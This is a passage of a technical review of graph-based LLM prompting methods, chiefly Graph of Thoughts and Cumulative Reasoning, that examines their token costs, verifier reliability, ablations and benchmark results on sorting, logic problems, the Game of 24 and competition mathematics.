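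This result casts some doubt on the idea that Graph of Thoughts succeeds because of an elaborate plan. Smaller pieces seem to have made the selection unnecessary, in line with the original advice to split a task until the model can usually solve each piece with one prompt. But Zebaze and colleagues changed the piece size, the procedure and some of the prompts together, so their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. On keyword counting, the two methods differ by only five texts in a hundred, too few to show which is better.

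### The price of more pieces

If smaller pieces are easier, why not cut the problem as finely as possible? The main obstacle is the fixed part of the prompt, meaning the instructions and worked examples that every call repeats. Suppose a text has $T$ tokens, the fixed part has $F$, and the program cuts the text into $m$ passages. One call per passage then takes

$$m\left(F + \frac{T}{m}\right) = mF + T$$

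input tokens. However many passages there are, the model reads the text only once, but the cost of the fixed part grows in proportion to $m$.

The sorting prompt has three worked examples, which show lists of 16, 32 and 64 numbers both unsorted and sorted. The model therefore processes 224 example numbers each time it sorts a piece of 16. Sorting a list of 128 takes at least eight such prompts, and so at least 1,792 example numbers. Keeping only the shortest example, which matches the size of the piece, would cut this minimum to 256.

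Besta and colleagues met this overhead in keyword counting when they went from four passages to eight. To reduce it, they used shorter examples in a third plan, which also allows a finer split, down to single sentences. Shortening the examples probably reduces accuracy only slightly, since short examples suit short pieces.

### Why the gain grows with length

The longer the input, the less likely the model is to get everything right in one reply. In *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, Riesen and von Niederhäusern (2026) gave a GPT-3.5 model tasks of increasing size, with 100 attempts at each size. The success rate fell with size on all four tasks: sorting, set intersection, keyword counting and adding up a list of digits.

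A rough calculation shows the effect of splitting the input. Suppose the model sorts 16 numbers correctly half the time, and a longer list is right only if each of its blocks of 16 is right, independently of the others. An attempt at a whole list of $n$ numbers then succeeds with probability $0.5^{n/16}$. The table compares two ways to use five calls per block. In the first, every call attempts the whole list. In the second, each call sorts one block, and the program keeps the best attempt at each block.

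| List length | One attempt at the whole list | At least one correct whole list, same number of calls | Every block correct, five calls each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25% | 94% (10 calls) | 94% |
| 64 | 6% | 72% (20 calls) | 88% |
| 128 | 0.4% | 15% (40 calls) | 78% |

In the 2023 results, splitting gains nothing over repeated attempts for lists of 32 numbers, but it gains a great deal for lists of 128. Without splitting, a single reply must get every block right, whereas the splitting plan can combine good attempts at each block from different replies. Splitting also produces far less text, since each call outputs 16 numbers instead of 128.

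The calculation leaves out merging, which also gets harder as the lists get longer. The plan keeps its advantage only as long as merging sorted lists is easier for the model than sorting.

Gimenes, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ARIES*, found a case where the advantage ran out. They tested sorting and set intersection on two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. For each task, an optimizer tuned the number of attempts at solving, merging and repairing, and they saved the best plan at three points in the search. These are the mean errors in sorting for the larger model:

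| List length | Direct prompting, one call | Three tuned graph plans |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.28 to 0.82 |
| 64 | 5.07 | 2.22 to 3.46 |
| 128 | 12.75 | 12.65 to 18.65 |

At 64 numbers, the plans cut errors by a third to slightly more than half. At 128, the best plan only matched a single call and the worst made 46% more errors, so the gain didn't keep growing with length as it had on GPT-3.5. The smaller model did benefit at 32 numbers, where direct prompting averaged 2.2 errors and the plans averaged 0.73 to 0.95.

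Merging probably explains much of this. Gimenes and colleagues estimated that, in the 32-number plan, sorting a piece succeeded 57% of the time, merging 60% and repairing a faulty list 12%. Longer lists need more merges, with longer outputs. In set intersection, merging never failed, and the plans for the larger model averaged between 0 and 2.54 errors on sets of 128, far fewer than the sorting plans did.

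Part of the failure at 128 may come from the tuning, though. The optimizer minimized a weighted sum of errors and calls. Saving one call counted for about a hundredth as much as avoiding one error for lists of 32, but about a fifth as much for lists of 128. The larger weight on calls at 128 favored plans that used fewer calls but made more errors, which would explain why the longest search produced the worst plan there. A plan with more calls might well have beaten direct prompting.

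### Newer models

Nobody seems to have run a Graph of Thoughts plan on any of these three tasks with a model released in 2025 or 2026. The evidence on newer models comes from single calls and from a related task.

In *SortBench*, Herbold (2025) had seven models sort lists of 2 to 256 items with one plain prompt. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines correct order, agreement with the input items and a valid output format, with more weight on longer lists. On ordinary numbers and English words without repeats, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.984 and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, scored 0.931. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-r1 came last with 0.562, although it is also trained to reason.

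A long list can score well with several items missing, so these scores aren't the share of lists sorted correctly. All the models still dropped or added items in long lists, as GPT-3.5 had done. Repeated items alone seem to cause fewer errors now. GPT-4o scored 0.998 and o3-mini 0.995 on diagnostic lists, some already sorted and some with every item appearing twice. These lists are an easier test than the 2023 ones, though, where each digit appears about 13 times in a list of 128.

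Riesen and von Niederhäusern also tested two newer models on adding up lists of up to 48 digits. Both kept a high success rate on longer lists than the older models had, but their success rates eventually declined too. The researchers conclude that better models only move the point at which a task becomes too long. This is plausible, but they tested only one task and two models. If it holds, newer models may be able to handle the 2023 lists of 32 to 128 numbers in a single call, and a new test would need longer lists.

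In the two re-implementations, Llama 3.1 made about as many errors on lists of 128 with a single call (12.75) as GPT-3.5 did with a plan of more than a hundred calls (12.7, measured by Fricke and colleagues). The comparison is only approximate, because the two groups may not have used the same lists.

### What the tasks leave out

A short program solves all three tasks exactly, with very little computation. In Python, `sorted(x)` sorts a list, `set(a) & set(b)` intersects two sets, and a loop over a list of country names counts the mentions. In the sorting test, o3-mini's reasoning summaries sometimes included a remark that Python's `sorted` would be more convenient. Anyone with a model that can write and run code has no practical reason to use the graph plans for these tasks.

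The tasks still make sense as experiments because their difficulty rises smoothly with input length and a few lines of code can count the errors. Riesen and von Niederhäusern similarly defend their list-summing task as a way to capture the general problem, not as a real use.

But the same properties make the tasks unusually well suited to a plan that splits and merges. A list of numbers can be split equally well at any point, the pieces don't depend on each other, and a known rule combines the results. Besta and colleagues point out that set intersection can be used to compare genomes and documents. Programs already do this when the elements match exactly. A language model would be useful for elements that match only in meaning, such as two contract clauses that impose the same duty in different words, but the experiment uses only numbers.

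## How does Cumulative Reasoning build an answer from checked steps?

In Cumulative Reasoning, the method of Zhang and colleagues, the model repeatedly proposes a step, a checker accepts or rejects it, and the program saves each accepted step for use in later ones. The method doesn't use the fixed plan of splits and merges that Graph of Thoughts uses, because in a logic problem it only becomes clear along the way which statements are worth combining. A fixed plan suits sorting, where a program can split the list before sorting any of it.

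### Three roles, usually one model

The proposer suggests a next step. The verifier judges whether the step is sound, and the program discards it if it isn't. The reporter decides when the accepted steps are enough to settle the question and writes the answer. The premises and accepted steps form a directed acyclic graph (DAG), with an arrow to each step from every premise or earlier step used to derive it.

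In most of the experiments, the same model played all three roles with the same weights, and only the prompts differed. On logic problems, all three prompts open with the same flattery (the model is to suppose that it is among the greatest scientists and logicians) and then diverge in what they ask and what they show:

- The proposer's prompt contains the premises and the hypothesis in question. It asks for a new statement that follows from the premises without outside knowledge and helps to settle the hypothesis.
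- The verifier's prompt contains the premises and the new statement, and asks whether the deduction is valid.
- The reporter's prompt contains everything, and asks whether the hypothesis is true, false or unknown.

The verifier's prompt leaves out the hypothesis. That seems sensible, since the hypothesis can't bias the judgment of a model that can't see it. The verifier doesn't have to be a language model, and Zhang and colleagues would ideally use a more formal system, such as a theorem prover or a Python interpreter.

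### Does Rock have wings?

To show how the steps connect, the researchers use a puzzle adapted from FOLIO, a set of logic problems in plain English. It has five premises:

1. All monkeys are mammals.
2. Every animal is either a monkey or a bird.
3. All birds can fly.
4. Anything that can fly has wings.
5. Rock is not a mammal, but Rock is an animal.

The derivation that Rock has wings takes six steps:

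| Step | Statement | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| a | Anything that isn't a mammal isn't a monkey | premise 1 |
| b | Rock is not a monkey | step a, premise 5 |
| c | Rock is a monkey or a bird | premises 2 and 5 |
| d | Rock is a bird | steps b and c |
| e | Rock can fly | step d, premise 3 |
| f | Rock has wings | step e, premise 4 |

Every step after a has two parents, but only step d has two parents that are themselves conclusions. Steps b and c don't depend on each other, so the proposer could find them in either order, and d has to wait for both. If a tree search had put b on one branch and c on another, no later thought could have used the two together. (A single chain of thought could, because everything the model has written so far is in its input. The difference from a chain is that a rejected step never gets into the input of later calls.)

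Suppose the proposer had also suggested that monkeys can't fly. Most people would agree, but the premises don't support it, so the verifier should reject it.

### The cycle on different tasks

The DAG in the Rock puzzle is larger than the ones in the logic experiments. There the program collects just two intermediate statements before the reporter gives a verdict, so a constant, not the reporter, determines when to stop. Each statement then has to cover more ground. One problem asks whether GPT-3 is popular, given that

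- all giant language models perform well,
- researchers use every model that performs well,
- any model that researchers use is popular,
- if BERT is a giant language model, so is GPT-3, and
- BERT is a giant language model.

With a chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 answered "unknown", citing a lack of information about GPT-3's performance. With Cumulative Reasoning, it first derived that GPT-3 is a giant language model with good performance, using two inferences from three premises. It then derived from this statement and one more premise that some researchers use GPT-3. The reporter had only one inference left to make.

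For the Game of 24, the program stores states, which are sets of remaining numbers, starting with the four given numbers. In each round it picks a stored state at random, and the proposer combines two of its numbers with one operation. The verifier then uses one prompt to check the arithmetic and whether the step uses only available numbers, and another to judge whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. The program stores the new state if it passes both checks. When the verifier finds a state that reaches 24, the reporter turns the steps that led there into one expression. Each search, or branch, lasts at most 50 rounds, and the program can run one to five branches in parallel.

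Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, an early round might compute 13 − 9 and store 4, 4, 10. A later round might return to the starting numbers, compute 10 − 4 and store 6, 9, 13. No round can combine these two results, because each new state comes from exactly one earlier state. This version of the method is therefore closer to a tree search than to the graph in the Rock puzzle, and becomes a DAG only when two routes reach the same numbers. Its advantage over Tree of Thoughts is that it can return to any accepted state in any round, including states that Tree of Thoughts would have dropped, and that it stops as soon as it has a solution.

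On MATH, a dataset of competition problems, the model writes a few hints, breaks the problem into simpler questions, answers them one by one and then writes the solution. In one problem, a polynomial $a_n x^n + \dots + a_0$ has integer coefficients and distinct integer roots, with $a_n = 2$ and $a_0 = 66$, and the task is to find the smallest possible $|a_{n-1}|$. GPT-4 answered 80 with a chain of thought but found the correct answer, 14, with Cumulative Reasoning.

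However, the solution that reaches the correct answer has wrong intermediate steps. The product of the roots is $(-1)^n a_0/a_n$, but one of GPT-4's hints gives it as $-a_0/a_n$, which holds only when $n$ is odd. GPT-4 then lists three possible sets of roots: −33 and 1; −11 and 3; and −3, 11 and −1. All three belong to polynomials whose constant term is −66 instead of 66. The final answer is still correct because flipping the signs in the last set corrects the constant term and leaves the absolute value of the sum at 7, which gives $2 \times 7 = 14$. The printed solution shows no verdicts from a verifier, and a competent verifier would have rejected all three sets.

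A further version, for mathematics, uses a Python interpreter to check steps. For each sub-question, and again for the final solution, the model sketches an answer, writes code to test it, reads the output and then gives its answer. All of this happens in one session, without a separate verifier model. Multiplying out the polynomials would have exposed the wrong roots, but only if the model had written that test. Code that started from the faulty hint would have repeated the mistake, even with correct arithmetic.

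### The theoretical argument

Zhang and colleagues also try to prove that their method does at least as well as a tree, and a tree at least as well as several independent chains. They compare the "arrival probability" of each method, meaning its chance of reaching the correct conclusion. For simplicity the problem has two steps. The model gets the first right with probability $p_1$ and, given a correct first step, the second with probability $p_2$. The argument has three premises:

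1. The verifier is nearly perfect, so the program discards wrong steps immediately. (An appendix makes it 100% accurate.)
2. The problem has exactly one correct reasoning path.
3. Extra checked context never hurts. With more accepted steps in its input, the proposer is at least as likely to get the next step right as it would be in a tree, and its chance never falls as further steps are added.

The comparison between chains and trees needs only the first two premises and a lemma. For any whole number of tries $n$,

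$$1-(1-p_1p_2)^n \;\le\; \big[1-(1-p_1)^n\big]\big[1-(1-p_2)^n\big]$$

The left side is the chance that at least one of $n$ independent chains gets both steps right. The right side is the chance of success when the method makes $n$ tries at the first step, keeps a correct one, and then makes $n$ tries at the second. If each step succeeds 30% of the time and $n = 5$, the independent chains succeed with probability $1 - 0.91^5$, or 38%, and checking step by step succeeds with probability $(1 - 0.7^5)^2$, or 69%.

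The lemma holds because a set of chains succeeds only if a single chain gets both steps right, while step-by-step checking can combine a correct first step from one try with a correct second step from another. Whenever some chain gets both steps right, step-by-step checking succeeds too, so it can't do worse. Splitting helped on long lists for the same reason.

The theorem labels the chains "self-consistency", but its formula counts a success if any chain is right. Self-consistency instead chooses its answer by a vote, which succeeded far less often on the Game of 24. The inequality still holds, since a vote can't return a correct answer that no chain produced.

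The gain from checking each step depends on which steps are difficult. Zhang and colleagues measured success rates on three Game of 24 puzzles, with 1,000 attempts each. On the puzzle with 6, 11, 12 and 13, the model got the first step right 64.8% of the time and the second 8.0%, while its success rate when solving the puzzle directly was 0.0%. At those step rates, the lemma gives a 23% chance of success with five attempts at the whole chain and 34% with five tries at each step. The gain is smaller than in the example above because nearly all the failures come from the second step, so more tries at the first add little.

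The remaining claim, that Cumulative Reasoning does at least as well as a tree, rests entirely on the third premise. For both methods, the arrival probability is the product of the chances of getting each step right. Under the premise, each of these chances is at least as high for Cumulative Reasoning as for the tree, so the product is too. The argument is valid, but someone who doubts that more context always helps has no reason to accept its conclusion. The researchers support the premise with intuition and with earlier work in which models improved their own output using feedback. They acknowledge that real models can behave less predictably, but expect a strong verifier to limit the resulting errors.

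The first premise matters just as much. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct steps but also 20% of wrong ones, and the program keeps the first step it accepts within five tries. Each step then comes out right about 61% of the time:

| Five tries, each step right 30% of the time | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| Whole chains, at least one right | 38% |
| Step by step, perfect verifier | 69% |
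| Whole chains, the program returns the first that the imperfect verifier accepts | 24% |
| Step by step, imperfect verifier | 37% |

Checking each step still beats checking whole chains with the same verifier, but the advantage has shrunk from 31 points to 13, and the success rate has fallen by almost half.

### Can a model check its own steps?

The printed logic examples offer a first look at how GPT-4 did as a verifier. Across five problems, they show ten intermediate statements, and two do not follow from the premises. In a problem about summarization models, a premise is that a model is always faithful if it uses content from the input documents. GPT-4 turned this around and stated that all faithful models use such content. The other mistake is worse:

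- The premises of the problem are that anyone with room for dessert has room for broccoli, that everyone at Luis's dinner party has room for dessert, and that Mauricia has no room for broccoli.
- It follows that Mauricia has no room for dessert either and can't be at the party.
- GPT-4 stated that everyone at the party, "including Mauricia", has room for dessert.

The final answer was correct in both problems because the reporter didn't need the bad statement. The researchers chose these examples to show their method succeeding, so we can't use them to estimate the error rate, but they do show that mistakes like these get past the checks.

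*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested the same model, GPT-4, more systematically, again on the Game of 24 but also on graph-coloring and planning problems. GPT-4 proposed complete solutions and judged them in separate calls. If it rejected a solution, the program added the criticism to the prompt and asked again, for up to 15 rounds. In almost all the domains, this gave worse results than a single attempt, mainly because GPT-4 often rejected correct solutions.

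Performance rose substantially when an exact checking program replaced GPT-4's judgment. The amount of detail in the program's feedback often made little difference. Most of the gain remained even without any feedback or history of earlier guesses, when GPT-4 answered the same prompt repeatedly until the program accepted a solution. So the improvement came mainly from making many attempts and reliably recognizing a good one.

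GPT-4 nevertheless does very well on the Game of 24 with Cumulative Reasoning, where it also checks itself. The two results are probably compatible, because the verifiers do different jobs. In Cumulative Reasoning, GPT-4 checks one operation on two numbers and looks ahead from the numbers that remain, whereas Stechly and colleagues had it judge a finished expression. A false rejection also does more harm in their loop, where the model loses a correct solution and is told that it was wrong. In Cumulative Reasoning, a false rejection wastes one round out of 50.

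Later work on reasoning models also favors checking small steps. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) distinguishes checks during the reasoning, where the model spots a possible error and fixes it within a few steps, from checks of the whole solution after a first answer. Checks during the reasoning were more frequent, at 19.1 per reasoning trace against 6.1. The corrected steps were more likely to be right than the ones they replaced, and more likely to contribute to a correct final answer. As earlier studies had found, most checks of the whole solution end by restating the answer, whether or not it is right.

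Still, a model may be good at judging whether a step is valid but bad at judging whether it can still lead to the answer, or the reverse. The Game of 24 setup has a separate verifier prompt for each judgment. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) similarly separates confidence in the current step from confidence in the whole attempt so far, and concludes that models don't monitor themselves reliably while they reason. It also cites an earlier finding that models can't locate their own errors but can correct them when someone points to the faulty step. If so, the verifier is the weakest part of the cycle, since its job is to find the errors.

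A further complication in mathematical reasoning is that many bad steps aren't plainly false. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the chance that a model would still reach the right answer from a partial solution by having the model finish it many times. In one example, this chance fell from 89% to 19% over the solution, yet no single step caused a statistically detectable drop. The average change was about five percentage points per step, and detecting a change that size would take roughly 1,600 continuations from before the step and as many from after it. A verifier that accepts or rejects steps one at a time would have little basis for its decisions here. The logic problems are easier in this respect, because a statement either follows from the premises or doesn't.

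Rejection can help anyway, because a few steps are much worse than the alternatives. Xiong and colleagues sampled 27 candidates for the next step from one partial solution. Half of them left the model with at least a 94% chance of success, and only two reduced it to 50% or less. The researchers then trained a small add-on to the model that decides whether to accept each step, and switched it off while the model was writing. On five sets of competition problems, the average accuracy of three reasoning models rose by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points, and the models wrote 21% to 40% more text. Rejecting steps at random had no consistent effect, so the gain didn't come just from trying again. A separately trained verifier did little better than random rejection, raising accuracy by 1.7 points for one model and lowering it slightly for the other two.

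These results suggest that a model can learn to check its own steps, but that prompting alone may not make it a good checker. The same goes for complete solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being explicitly trained to, and they also became good at judging other models' solutions.

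Without such training, the results are mixed. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), the open model Falcon-40B checked its own steps for relevance and consistency, and code recomputed any arithmetic the model had extracted from them. The program sampled 40 chains per question and kept the one with the best combined score, which also included the probability the model assigned to its own text. This beat keeping the most probable chain on six of nine datasets, including all three mathematical ones, which were the only ones where code did part of the checking. The researchers had first asked the model to improve its faulty answers, but this didn't work well, as earlier researchers had also found.

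Checks by code also fall slightly short of the near-perfect verifier assumed in the theorem, even when the tool is exact. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes lightweight automatic checks of the claims a model makes while it reasons. A checker that sees a claim without its context can reject one that is true under the problem's assumptions. For example, $\sqrt{x^2} = x$ is false in general but true if the problem states that $x$ is positive. Errors in other claims go undetected when the checker tests only a sample of values, fails to extract the claim or runs out of time.

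### Does more context help?

The experiments with Cumulative Reasoning hardly test the premise that more accepted steps never hurt, because the proposer is never given many of them. On logic problems, there are only two accepted steps. On the Game of 24, the store of accepted steps can grow, but the proposer works from the numbers in one state and a list of steps to avoid.

The limited evidence is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues removed what they call the random choice of premises from their method, GPT-3.5's accuracy on logic problems fell by about four points. This feature apparently picks which premises the proposer sees, since the proposer's prompt asks for a deduction from two given premises. If that reading is right, the model did better with a small selection than with everything at once, which fits poorly with the idea behind the method. But the two statements in the GPT-3 problem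 clearly helped, since GPT-4 had failed to reach the conclusion from the same premises without them.

More text does not always help. When Xiong and colleagues forced three models to reason for longer, accuracy fell slightly for two and rose by about three points for the third. They also found that the chance of success fell, on average, as partial solutions got longer. Neither result directly refutes the premise, because the added text was unchecked and some of it was presumably wrong, while the premise concerns steps that a near-perfect verifier has accepted.

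A wrong step in a tree affects only the branch below it. In Cumulative Reasoning, if an ordinary verifier accepts a wrong step, the program can pass it to the proposer in every later round, and nothing in the method removes it. Suppose the proposer is right four times in five, and the verifier again accepts 90% of correct steps and 20% of wrong ones. About 5% of accepted steps will then be wrong, and a store of ten steps has a 58% chance of containing no errors. Some errors will do no harm, like the statement about Mauricia, but others could be used in a later deduction. Graph of Thoughts allows for deletion in its formal model. Cumulative Reasoning could do something equivalent if its verifier re-examined old steps when new ones contradicted them.

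## How much do graph methods gain on logic, puzzles and mathematics?

Cumulative Reasoning beat the other prompting methods on every logic, puzzle and mathematics benchmark that Zhang and colleagues ran themselves, by margins ranging from less than half a percentage point to 24 points. When another group tested it on logic problems with GPT-4, it led Tree of Thoughts by about two points or less. In the only experiment that tested the method with parts removed, removing the verifier eliminated most of the gain.

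### Logic problems in plain English

FOLIO, the source of the GPT-3 problem, contains 1,435 short logic problems whose answer is "true", "false" or "unknown". In one of them, the premises include that platypuses and echidnas are the only mammals that lay eggs, and that hyraxes are mammals but neither of these. The model has to judge the claim that hyraxes lay eggs, which is false. Zhang and colleagues used only the problems that draw on Wikipedia pages, about half of the total. They set a few aside as worked examples and dropped some without source labels, which left 534 problems, a set they call FOLIO-wiki. Random guessing would get a third of them right. These are the percentages of correct answers, with 16 chains for self-consistency:

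| Model | Direct prompting | Chain of thought | Self-consistency | Cumulative Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 44.75 | 49.06 | 52.43 | 53.37 |
| LLaMA-65B | 67.42 | 67.42 | 70.79 | 72.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.92 | 64.61 | 63.33 | 73.03 |
| GPT-4 | 80.52 | 84.46 | 85.02 | 87.45 |

Only GPT-3.5 gained a lot over self-consistency. The lead was 13 problems with GPT-4 (467 against 454), and five and seven problems with two open LLaMA models from Meta.

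The Cumulative Reasoning paper prints five problems that GPT-4 got wrong with a chain of thought and right with Cumulative Reasoning. In all five, the chain ended in "unknown" although the premises settled the question. In the one about whether hyraxes lay eggs, GPT-4 noted that they are neither platypuses nor echidnas, then concluded that there was no direct information about their eggs. Some of the gain may therefore come from pushing the model toward a definite answer. The template for the reporter ends with "Now we know that the Hypothesis is" and a slot marked "True or False", although the instructions above it also allow "unknown". Separate scores for problems whose correct answer is "unknown" would test this idea, because a method that only discourages that answer should do worse on them.

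Zhang and colleagues also tried AutoTNLI, in which the model decides whether a table of facts supports a statement, for example whether a table of details about a film supports a claim about its length. On 1,000 such pairs, LLaMA-65B scored 72.5% with Cumulative Reasoning, 63.2% with a chain of thought, 61.7% with self-consistency and 59.7% with direct prompting. The paper's text gives the lead over self-consistency as 12.8%, but that is the lead over direct prompting. The correct figure is 10.8 points.

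### The 74 removed problems

GPT-4 with Cumulative Reasoning reached 98.04% on a second version of FOLIO-wiki, from which the researchers had removed 74 problems they considered faulty. They gave five reasons:

| Reason for removal | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The premises leave out common knowledge or contradict it | 9 | Zaha Hadid was born in 1950. The dataset's answer to whether she was born in 1982 is "unknown", since no premise rules out being born twice. |
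| Too ambiguous for a clear answer | 37 | Untreated stonefish stings are deadly, and heat treats them. Will a sting treated with heat cause death? |
| The premises contradict each other | 2 | William Dickinson sat in the House of Commons, but belonged to a group whose supporters got no seat in Parliament. |
| Vague wording or typing errors | 2 | The premises use both "palstave" and "paalstab", possibly for the same thing. |
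| The dataset's answer is wrong | 24 | Fort Carillon was in New France, which is not in Europe. The dataset's answer to whether the fort was in Europe is "unknown". |

Some of these removals, such as the Fort Carillon problem, are hard to dispute, but others are less convincing. The appendix prints three of the 37 ambiguous problems in full. The dataset labels all three "unknown", and each time the researchers explain that the conclusion isn't certain, which seems to support that label. The appendix identifies only 32 of the 37 by number.

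The removal raised every method's score with GPT-4:

| Method | All 534 problems | The 460 that remained | Right answers among the 74 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 80.52% | 89.57% | 18 |
| Chain of thought | 84.46% | 95.00% | 14 |
| Self-consistency | 85.02% | 96.09% | 12 |
| Cumulative Reasoning | 87.45% | 98.04% | 16 |

The last column is the difference between the two counts of correct answers, and assumes that both come from the same run. Guessing would get about 25 of the 74 right, so every method did worse than chance. This could be because many of the dataset's answers were wrong, since a model that reasons well will disagree with them, or because the reviewers looked for faults mainly among problems that GPT-4 missed. The method's developers did the review, so the 98% figure shouldn't be compared with scores on the original set.

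The comparison between methods is safer, because the same problems were removed for every method. Cumulative Reasoning's lead over self-consistency fell from 13 problems to 9, but its relative gain looks much larger after the removal. On the full set, Cumulative Reasoning made 67 errors and self-consistency made 80, so Cumulative Reasoning made 16% fewer. On the reduced set, it made 9 and self-consistency made 18, which the researchers describe as nearly doubling the effectiveness.

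Cumulative Reasoning's lead of nine problems is small, and whether it could be luck depends on how many errors the two methods share. If self-consistency missed all nine problems that Cumulative Reasoning missed, plus nine more, two equally good methods would differ this much about one time in 250. If the two methods shared no errors, they would differ this much about one time in eight.

### Taking the method apart

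Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their method on FOLIO-wiki with GPT-3.5. They removed the verifier, the random choice of premises for the proposer, or both:

| | Random choice of premises | No random choice |
|---|---|---|
| With verifier | 73.03% | 68.73% |
| Without verifier | 64.23% | 67.23% |

Plain chain of thought scored 64.61%, or 345 problems right, while the method without its verifier got 343 right. The model still derived two intermediate statements and used them in its verdict, but without verification they didn't improve the result.

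Removing the verifier alone lowered the score by 8.8 points, but removing both the verifier and the random choice of premises lowered it by only 5.8. Random choice raised the score by 4.3 points with a verifier and lowered it by 3.0 without one. A plausible explanation is that random premises lead to more varied statements, both good and bad, and that variety helps only when something filters out the bad ones. Selection among several attempts works the same way in Graph of Thoughts.

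The data are too limited to establish that explanation, though. A score of about 65% on 534 problems has a margin of error of roughly four points. The verifier's 8.8-point gain is probably real, but the 3.0-point loss and the verifier's 1.5-point gain without random choice could both be noise. The researchers also ran the test on only one model, the one that gained most from the method. With GPT-4, the full method beat a chain of thought by 3.0 points, so there was much less gain to divide among the parts.

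None of the variants isolates the effect of the graph. That would require a version that verifies each step but lets it build only on the previous one.

### Another group's comparison

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DetermLR*, ran Cumulative Reasoning and Tree of Thoughts on the same logic benchmarks, as competitors to a method of their own. Besides 204 validation problems from FOLIO, they used:

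- LogiQA, multiple-choice questions from China's civil service exam. In a problem of this type, three of five people in a row are candidates, with exactly one among the first two and one among the last two, so the person in the middle must be the third.
- ProofWriter, artificial problems made of simple facts and if-then rules, which might ask whether Gary is round.
- PrOntoQA, which is similar to ProofWriter.
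- LogicalDeduction, where the model works out an order, such as who finished third in a golf tournament, from clues like "Amy finished above Ana".

These are the results with GPT-4, in percent:

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Self-consistency | Tree of Thoughts | Cumulative Reasoning | DetermLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (179 problems) | 38.55 | 40.43 | 43.02 | 45.25 | 54.19 |
| ProofWriter (600) | 67.41 | 69.33 | 70.33 | 71.67 | 79.17 |
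| FOLIO validation (204) | 67.65 | 68.14 | 69.12 | 69.11 | 75.49 |
| PrOntoQA | 91.00 | 93.40 | 97.60 | 98.20 | 98.60 |
| LogicalDeduction (300) | 73.33 | 74.67 | 76.83 | 78.33 | 85.00 |

On FOLIO, Cumulative Reasoning and Tree of Thoughts both solved 141 problems, and their accuracy scores differ in the second decimal only because of rounding. Cumulative Reasoning solved four more problems on LogiQA and eight more on ProofWriter. With GPT-3.5, its lead was larger, about five points on LogiQA, ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction, but the two methods tied again on FOLIO. Cumulative Reasoning also took less time per problem, about 100 seconds compared with 143.

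These figures may understate what Cumulative Reasoning can do, because researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's method. But they may understate Tree of Thoughts for the same reason, and Zhang and colleagues reprint the GPT-4 figures for four of these benchmarks in their own appendix.

DetermLR also builds new statements from stored ones, but the model first scores each premise for relevance to the question. It picks the most relevant one and then looks for others that would combine well with it. The program stores a new statement in memory only if it is valid, useful and not a repetition. It also records failed attempts there so that the model can avoid them. When Sun and colleagues replaced the relevant premises with random ones, accuracy fell by 4.7 to 6.9 points on four benchmarks. When they removed the memory instead, it fell by 7.8 to 14.5 points. The memory result is better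 evidence for keeping earlier steps than the ablation of Cumulative Reasoning, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of storing accepted statements from that of storing failures.

### The Game of 24

The Game of 24 produced the largest gain in points. Zhang and colleagues used the same 100 puzzles as Yao and colleagues. They come from the website 4nums.com, which orders its puzzles by how long people take to solve them, and Stechly and colleagues identify them as numbers 901 to 1,000 on that list. The table also counts the states that each search visited, which isn't a measure of tokens or money:

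| Method, with GPT-4 | Puzzles solved | Average number of states visited |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts, five candidates kept per round | 74% | 61.72 |
| Cumulative Reasoning, one branch | 84% | 11.68 |
| Two branches | 94% | 13.70 |
| Three branches | 97% | 14.25 |
| Four branches | 97% | 14.77 |
| Five branches | 98% | 14.86 |

A single branch solves 84% of the puzzles, 10 points more than Tree of Thoughts. The other 14 points of the lead come from running more branches. If each branch had an 84% chance on every puzzle, two branches would solve 97% of them. They solved 94%, so a few puzzles are probably hard for every branch.

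These results are not evidence for merging, because the method works as a tree search on this task. It may not need its ability to return to any stored state, either. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) proves that the fastest search, on average, keeps generating from its best state until it finds a better one, then continues from there and never has to return to an older state. The method is named for the shape of this search, a single path with dead ends branching off it. The proof assumes that the program knows exactly how far each state is from a solution, while a language model's estimates are much rougher. A version adapted to rough estimates solved 81% of the puzzles in the better of two runs and used about a fifth fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts.

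Later comparisons suggest that searching matters far more on this puzzle than whether the search is a tree or a graph. *MDToC* (2025) compares a tree method and a method it labels GoT on four OpenAI models:

| Model | Direct prompting, no examples | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2% | 19% | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3% | 56% | 62% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 88% | 90% |

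The tree added between 17 and 78 points to direct prompting, and the graph added another 2 to 7.

### Competition mathematics

MATH is a collection of competition problems at five levels of difficulty, including the earlier problem about a polynomial with distinct integer roots. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 of them. Their main baseline is a chain-of-thought prompt whose worked examples have many steps. They also ran both their own method and this baseline with progressive-hint prompting, which feeds the model's earlier answers back to it as hints.

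| Method | Without hints | With progressive hints |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, eight examples | 48.8% | 53.8% |
| Cumulative Reasoning, four examples | 54.2% | 58.0% |

The leads are 5.4 and 4.2 points, or 27 and 21 problems. The gain varied by subject. Without hints, Cumulative Reasoning was 10.5 points ahead on probability but 3.5 points behind on precalculus.

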